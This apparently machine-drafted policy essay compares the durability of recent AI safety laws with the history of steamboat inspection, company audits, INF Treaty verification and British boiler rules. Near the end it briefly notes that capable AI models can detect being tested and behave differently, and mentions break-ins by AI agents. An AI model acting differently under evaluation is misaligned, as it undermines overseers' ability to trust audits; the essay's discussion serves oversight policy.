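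The study covers only bills that passed, and its evidence ends in 2022. Its claim that the chance for bipartisan cooperation has since narrowed is plausible but goes beyond the data. Even so, the triggers it identifies fit the events of 2026 fairly well. Colorado's 2024 act defined the problem as discrimination and used a demanding tool. Its replacement relies on notices and explanations, and it passed with Republicans, including the Senate minority leader, among the sponsors listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). SB 315 in Illinois also used a fairly demanding tool, but it addressed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously. The Minnesota case fits badly, because Trump's Justice Department sided with xAI even though opposition to sexual deepfakes is hardly partisan and Trump had signed a federal law against them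 in 2025.

### Money against the RAISE Act's sponsor

Opponents can also campaign against the politicians behind a law. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the network that Greg Brockman helps fund, chose the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman, was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network had announced more than $100 million in funding, and Bores used its attacks to raise money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group.

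The spending has not undone the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed a month after the network named Bores as its target. The industry had more effect on the act earlier, when legislators dropped the audits. Votes on later bills are better evidence of whether the spending deters legislators than one congressional race, in which voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. Illinois legislators knew about the campaign against Bores when they passed a stricter law than his in May. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so the legislators had less reason to fear a similar campaign.

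### What makes a rule hard to remove

People who study policy reversals point to several things that can protect a rule. The table compares six cases.

| Rule | Statute? | In force when opponents moved against it? | Who earns money from it? | Similar rules elsewhere? | Support in both parties? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | No | Yes | Hardly anyone | Few | No | Revoked |
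| Colorado's 2024 act | Yes | No | A few advisers | No | Limited | Replaced |
| EU high-risk duties | Yes | No | Certification bodies | Same law in 27 countries | Broad in 2024 | Postponed |
| New York City hiring audits | Yes | No serious attempt | Some bias auditors | No | Hardly tested | Kept, seldom followed |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | Hardly anyone | New York and Illinois | Partial | Still law |
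| Illinois audits | Yes | Start in 2028 | Audit firms | No | Yes | Not yet tested |

Statutes lasted longer than Biden's executive order because more people have to agree to change them. Trump could revoke the order alone, but he could not get Congress to block the states' laws. A statute offers little protection when the legislature that passed it has second thoughts, as Colorado's did.

A company has much less reason to lobby against a law once it has paid to comply. Suppose compliance costs $10 million to set up and $2 million a year to maintain. Before the company has spent anything, repeal would save it $20 million over five years. After it has paid the set-up cost, repeal would save it only $10 million over the same five years, and might help new competitors, who would no longer have to pay to comply.

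Colorado and the EU both weakened or delayed duties in the last months before companies had to meet them, while the EU left unchanged the duties that developers were already meeting. This suggests that a rule is most vulnerable between its passage and its start date. For the Illinois audit requirement, that period will last almost 18 months. The extra year that won over doubtful senators also gave opponents another year to remove the requirement before anyone has paid for an audit.

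**A profession that depends on a rule** may help defend it. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft and defend Idaho's 2019 law because software that released more defendants would have taken customers from its members. AI auditors might defend the Illinois law in the same way. But none of the reversed rules supported a large profession, so these cases cannot show whether one would have saved them. New York City's law created a market for bias auditors, yet most employers still published no audit results.

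**Matching laws.** No other state had a law like Colorado's, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. The laws in California, New York and Illinois, however, largely match. CSIS found that such frontier AI bills share core duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Governor Pritzker hopes the states' laws will become a national model. Companies that face the same duties in three big states gain little from repeal in one of them. But Congress could override all three laws at once, and the duties they share don't include audits.

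The Senate's vote in 2025 and Illinois's in 2026 suggest that support from both parties protects state rules, but that support can disappear quickly. In 1988 large majorities of both parties in Congress expanded Medicare to cover catastrophic illness. Many older Americans were furious when they learned that they would have to pay for it, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Support in Illinois is untested because nobody there has had to pay for an audit yet.

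### Could Congress override the Illinois audits?

Congress has the most power to undo the Illinois law, and its proposals have become less restrictive toward states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred certain state AI laws for three years. They later introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing.

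That text would threaten the audit duty, the main thing Illinois added to the California and New York laws. An audit duty already enacted might survive, depending on how courts read the word "new", but the text would probably stop other states from copying Illinois.

On 19 November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep rules that protect people more. Its chances in the House improve when Democrats take control in January, but a bill would still have to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature.

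Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which of two rules is more protective. For example, a federal law might require a government-approved auditor to test a developer's models against a national standard every two years. Illinois requires an audit every year, but only of whether the developer follows the state's rules and its own framework. A developer could argue that the federal rule replaces the state's because the federal audit covers more, while Illinois could argue that its rule survives because its audits are more frequent. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in the bill that yearly state audits survive.

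## How did inspection become law for earlier technologies?

Illinois will not require frontier developers to undergo audits before 2028, so nobody knows yet what the audits will find or whether the requirement will survive. Inspection laws for steamboats, company accounts and nuclear missiles have much longer records. Britain's Red Flag Acts, by contrast, restricted a technology without requiring its inspection.

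### Steamboats

Boilers on American steamboats usually exploded at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. By one historian's estimate, boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in the House of Representatives to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after it left committee. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and other states, including Illinois, followed. But each state's law covered only travel within that state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws "virtually ineffective". In 1832, two years after an explosion near Memphis killed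 about 60 people, Congress considered but did not pass a bill for federally funded inspections. The bill would also have banned crews from raising steam in a stopped boat without enough water.

Most opponents were Democrats, who thought that federal inspection would violate owners' property rights, though two Democratic presidents supported legislation. Engineers also disagreed about why boilers exploded. One theory was that the water inside turned into hydrogen, which blew up. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find the cause, and between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's researchers tested the theories, blowing up some boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory, but the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

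The Senate passed a steamboat inspection bill in early 1838. That April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and the House then acted on the bill. Kingdon would expect this sequence, in which a proposal already exists when a disaster happens.

The U.S. *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required federal judges to appoint skilled inspectors who had no financial interest in making steam engines. Every six months an inspector had to examine a boat's boilers and state whether, in his opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". The owner had to display the inspector's certificate on board. But the act set no testing method or strength standard for boilers. The inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, write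 that inspections were often careless when they were not fraudulent.

Congress replaced this system in August 1852. Seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new act required a yearly test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water under pressure. A high-pressure boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch had to withstand 150. Engineers and pilots on passenger boats needed licences, and could lose them for failing to point out defects. An owner whose boat failed could appeal, but could not take it to a different board of inspectors until he had fixed the faults. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, on salaries of $1,500 a year, to check the work of the local boards.

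The act included both main features of the failed 1832 bill: public money for inspections, which western shipowners had asked for, and a rule on the water supply of a stationary boat. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop an 1838 rule under which courts treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. If AI companies accepted audits in Illinois partly to avoid new liability, they made a similar exchange.

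Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled, and found that the 1852 act had a measurable effect but the 1838 act did not. Based on the earlier trend, they expected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, and there were 2.2. By 1860 the gap was much smaller, at 3.7 expected and 2.2 actual, because the trend was already downward. Boats had begun to use better water gauges and pumps that kept working at the dock, many of them shortly before 1852, so the act probably didn't cause the whole drop. Still, when the researchers reran the analysis as though the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect.

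The 1852 system still left inspection to local officials, which was a serious weakness too. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review article that compares SB 1047 with earlier regulation, attributes over 1,700 deaths to corruption and lax enforcement as well as the boiler. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a stronger national service, whose duties the Coast Guard now carries out.

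For boilers on land, private inspection came before law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year after the *Sultana* disaster, as Design World recounts, and inspected the boilers it insured. Mechanical engineers published a code for testing boilers in 1884. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote its own boiler rules, and the engineers' society followed with a national code that states gradually adopted. Schuett and colleagues described a similar path for AI, from private practice to written standards to law. On steamboats, the law came first and the standards followed 14 years later.

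### Company accounts

Large American companies began hiring outside auditors long before the law required it, mainly to reassure investors and lenders. In 1900 a federal commission on industry proposed requiring the largest corporations to publish audited accounts every year. Many executives regarded their accounts as private, and Congress did not act. By 1926, more than four-fifths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had an outside auditor.

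Between the crash of 1929 and the summer of 1932, American shares lost almost 90 percent of their value. The Swedish businessman Ivar Kreuger, whose securities were popular with American investors, killed himself in March 1932, and accountants then discovered that he had invented many of his assets. Senate hearings on Wall Street kept the subject in the newspapers. Richard Whitney, the president of the Stock Exchange, led the opposition to federal regulation of the exchanges. (He later went to prison for embezzlement.)

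When Congress took up its first securities law in 1933, senators asked who should do the auditing, and some suggested government auditors. Arthur Carter, who led the accountants' society in New York, told them that private accountants could do it. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants.

The Securities Act of 1933 generally requires a company offering new shares to the public to have an independent accountant certify its accounts. A second law in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and allowed it to require yearly audited accounts from listed companies. Companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

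In 1938, about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, turned out not to exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork for the goods without visiting the warehouses. Professional practice did not then require a visit, so they could say they had followed it. Within months, accountants changed their standards to require auditors to watch companies count their stock and to ask customers to confirm what they owed. The Illinois law leaves AI auditors in much the same position McKesson's auditors had been in, because they can check a company's records of a safety test without running the test.

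Barkley's question came up again in the 1970s, after another run of corporate scandals. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed an organisation to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audited public companies. The profession had just set up a system in which audit firms reviewed each other, and Moss's bill did not pass. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and $27 million for consulting and other work.

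The Enron scandal alone may not have been enough to pass a law regulating auditors. The Senate's bill was making slow progress when the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misreported $3.8 billion in expenses. The Senate passed the bill 99 to 0 in July, and President Bush signed the final version, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on 30 July. Again, the ideas were older than the scandal. In 2000 the SEC had tried to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, but it retreated under pressure from the largest audit firms.

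The act banned much of that consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Listed companies fund most of its work through a compulsory levy, so no company can withhold money because it dislikes an inspection. Each company still pays its own auditor, but its independent directors now do the hiring, instead of the managers whose figures the auditor checks.

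Inspectors still find many bad audits. In 46 percent of the audits that the oversight board reviewed in 2023, the auditor lacked adequate evidence for its opinion. The board chooses many of its cases because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after some of its partners used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

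### Nuclear missiles

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control nuclear energy and inspect nuclear sites in every country. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and for decades it refused on-site inspection of its nuclear weapons because, as The American Conservative notes, it feared the inspectors would be spies.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating an end to nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to look for secret underground explosions, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides could not agree on a number, so the treaty they signed that summer banned tests everywhere except underground.

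The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted large cuts in nuclear weapons. In March 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise, and offered to go further than the US government wanted, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019).

Demanding inspections had been easy when the Soviets seemed certain to refuse, but the Americans now had to think about Soviet inspectors visiting their own factories. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* describes how they cut back their demands that summer. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, worried that the Soviets would use inspections to steal technology, and European governments with American missiles on their soil had doubts too.

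Officials also said they could ask for less inspection because Gorbachev had since accepted a complete ban, instead of the earlier plan for each side to keep 100 warheads. A ban is easier to check because any missile an inspector finds is a violation. If some missiles were legal, the inspector would have to work out whether the total exceeded the limit. Schelling had argued that "none" is an easier limit to keep than "a few".

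Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked each side's declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed and made visits at short notice. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors outside a former missile plant in the other to check vehicles as they left. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, which comes to 185.

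The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. In International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), the American representative counts 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, or 851 altogether. (The State Department gives 851 for the United States alone and 540 for the other side, which looks like a mix-up. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) put the American number at 452 by mid-1994, not counting the monitoring at the factory gate.)

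Inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, but the ban on the missiles was supposed to be permanent. The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013, according to NTI, and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. The end of inspections may not explain the violations. The short-notice visits covered sites that the governments had declared, so inspectors could have missed a new missile that Russia built or tested somewhere else.

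### The Red Flag Acts

In Victorian Britain, heavy steam-powered road vehicles damaged the roads and frightened horses. Parliament set the first national speed limits for them in 1861, at 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. In 1865 it cut the limits to 4 and 2. It also required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

Makers and users of steam traction engines disliked these rules. Railways and coach companies benefited from them, and popular accounts often attribute the rules to their lobbying. In 1878 Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag but still required someone to walk in front of the engine.

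The first practical petrol cars appeared in Germany in the mid-1880s. The 1865 act covered any road locomotive not powered by animals, so a light car needed a person on foot ahead of it, just as a ten-ton traction engine did. Wealthy motorists campaigned against this, and some drove without the walker. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. In 1903 it raised the limit to 20 but required owners to register their cars and display number plates.

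*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reasonably describes the acts as regulation that caused unintended harm, but the harm to the car industry is easy to exaggerate. There were no practical cars for the first 20 years, and the rules on light vehicles ended about a decade after cars appeared. Britain fell behind France and Germany in that decade, but it might have done so anyway because it already had an excellent railway network.

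Under the 1865 law, a vehicle with good brakes had the same low speed limit as one with bad brakes, and nobody learned which vehicles were dangerous. An inspection law would at least have produced that information. The law's definition also stayed in force long enough to cover machines that Parliament did not have in mind. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models has the opposite fault, because it misses some capable new models that its drafters presumably wanted to cover.

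### British factory boilers

People remember these cases because a law resulted. Judging whether disasters lead to inspection also requires looking at disasters that did not, such as the boiler explosions in Victorian Britain's factories. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports 486 recorded deaths from boiler explosions on land in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while 244 passengers died on the whole railway network.

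At an inquest in 1851, the engineer William Fairbairn called for a boiler inspection scheme and suggested that either local authorities or the government might oversee it. By 1853 he had turned against a government role. Two years later he and a group of Manchester factory owners founded an association that sent its own inspectors to members' boilers. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

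The inspectors seem to have done good work where owners let them in. But in 1870 private bodies covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and the owners who joined were often the careful ones. The inspectors could not shut down a dangerous boiler. One insurance company told Parliament that it could only refuse to renew the policy, and that some owners kept using the boiler, at times with disastrous consequences.

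Three members of Parliament introduced a bill for government inspection of boilers in 1869. The private inspection bodies lobbied against it, and its sponsors withdrew it without a debate. Parliament then appointed a committee to study the problem, whose chairman helped run the Manchester association. The committee advised against compulsory inspection of any kind, partly because owners might stop feeling responsible for their own boilers. In 1882 Parliament passed a law, but it provided for official investigation only after a boiler exploded. Regular examination of factory boilers did not become compulsory until 1901.

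Parliament had passed laws on boilers in trains in 1840 and in passenger steamships in 1851, and it inspected mines, so the death toll in factories was not too small for it to notice. Bartrip argues that Parliament held back on factory boilers because no important group consistently wanted them inspected. Trade unions took up the subject only in the 1870s and cared more about licensing the men who tended the boilers. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. Most of the victims were workers, who could seldom afford to sue. Private inspection also made it easier to say that somebody was already dealing with the problem.

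By 1882 deaths had fallen to 37, about half the yearly average of the 1860s, perhaps because manufacturers were using steel and better construction methods. This fall was weakening the pressure for a law. Pressure for AI legislation could weaken in the same way if companies improve their safeguards before legislators act, though inspection would then also be less necessary.

Modern disasters can also fail to produce a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

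### The cases side by side

| Case | Years from proposal to law | Did a disaster come first? | Did private inspection exist already? | Who paid the inspector? | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | 6 to the weak law, 20 to the strong one | Yes, both times | Very little | Owners, then the government | The weak law lasted 14 years; the strong one led to today's system |
| US company audits | 33 | Yes | Yes, at most listed companies | The company | Yes |
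| US oversight of auditors | 24 | Yes | Yes, by rival audit firms | Listed companies, through a levy | Yes, despite an attempt at repeal in 2025 |
| INF Treaty | 41 | No | No | The government that sent the inspector | Inspections ran for 13 years as planned; the treaty ended after 31 |
| Red Flag Acts | 4, from the first speed limits | No major one | No | There was no inspector; the owner paid the walker | Light vehicles became exempt after 31 years |
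| British factory boilers | About 50 | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, for under a fifth of boilers | The owner | Compulsory only from 1901 |

The starting dates are debatable, since somebody had nearly always suggested the idea before its first well-known proposal. Counting from the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, Illinois took six years to require AI audits, which is fast compared with the earlier cases. It also acted before any AI disaster on the scale of the *Moselle*. No such disaster prompted the INF Treaty either, and in both cases the parties facing inspection had changed their minds.

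Private inspection helped bring about some laws and prevent others. In 1933, Congress could require audits without creating a profession because private auditors already existed. In 1869 and 1978, private schemes helped opponents argue that a law was unnecessary. The outcome may have depended on whether private inspectors stood to gain from the law. The Securities Act sent customers to accountants, while the British bill of 1869 would have put government inspectors in competition with private ones.

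If that is right, AI audit firms are likely to support laws like the one in Illinois and be less enthusiastic about the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside companies. The voluntary audits promised at the White House in September might train the people a later law would need, or they might give lawmakers a reason not to pass one.

### Who should pay the inspector?

The $5 fee of 1838 did not depend on what the inspector found, so it would have met the Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result, but the inspections were still poor. An inspector paid a fixed fee per inspection earns more by working quickly, and he has a reason to please an owner who will need another inspection in six months.

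Suppose an AI auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and could keep the contract for ten years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract straight away by 30 percentage points, publishing it costs the auditor about

0.3 × $10 million = $3 million

in expected profit. If the law made developers change auditors every three years, the most the auditor could lose would be $3 million, and the expected cost would fall to $0.9 million. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. American law only makes the partner in charge of the audit step aside after five, and the same firm can stay. Illinois has no limit of either kind for AI auditors.

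A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how payment affects auditing. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran the trial with the state regulator and 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

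The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show that the change in payment alone made auditors honest. The fact that somebody could check their readings might have mattered more. Public money isn't enough either, because the steamboat *Sultana* sailed under the system Congress had created to end the $5 fee.

A state could try much of the Gujarat system on AI companies fairly cheaply. Only a few developers are large enough to fall under the Illinois law, so they could pay into a fund that the state would use to hire and assign auditors. Checking the auditors by repeating their work would be harder. Two people who measure smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a company "substantially" complied with its own framework.

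### What carries over to AI?

Boilers exploded often enough to show that the 1838 act was not working. The catastrophes that Illinois's audits are meant to prevent are likely to be much rarer. If audits reduced their frequency from once in 50 years to once in 100, several decades without one would be only weak evidence that the audits had worked. Smaller incidents, such as the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, are a more promising measure, provided companies report them consistently.

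Steamboat inspectors also had a test that worked even though people still disagreed in the late 1840s about what caused boiler explosions. A boiler that held one and a half times its working pressure had a margin of safety whichever theory was right. An AI auditor can also put a model under unusual stress, for example by trying hard to make it help with a weapon. Unlike a boiler, though, a capable model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently. AI auditors also have no accepted equivalent of the extra 50 percent of pressure.

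The history of accounting weakens the argument that AI audits must wait for agreed standards. American accountants had only loose standards in 1933, and they wrote many of the stricter ones after the law had created demand for audits and scandals had exposed gaps in the existing rules. This supports the view of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that a law can help create the auditors it needs. But investors lost savings in those scandals, and the worst failures of AI might be much harder to recover from.

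An accountant could also check a company's claims with someone outside it. If a company says it has $10 million in the bank, the accountant can ask the bank. An AI auditor can do this for some claims, such as how much computing power a developer rented from a cloud provider. But nearly all the evidence for a claim that staff tested a model thoroughly comes from the developer, so the auditor depends heavily on access to its records and people.

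Arms control is most useful as a precedent for those who want an international limit on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors while they still distrusted each other, which suggests that rival governments can agree to inspection. Because each could inspect the other, each also had a reason to treat the other's inspectors properly. However, the INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, while any agreement on AI would probably have to leave most AI legal, so inspectors would be checking compliance with a limit instead of a ban.

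AI inspectors would also need something to count. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20 missiles, and inspectors had accounted for all of them by May 1991. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the computation used in training instead. That computation runs on chips in data centres, which are large enough to find and count. But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation, so the same number of chips could train more capable models a few years later.
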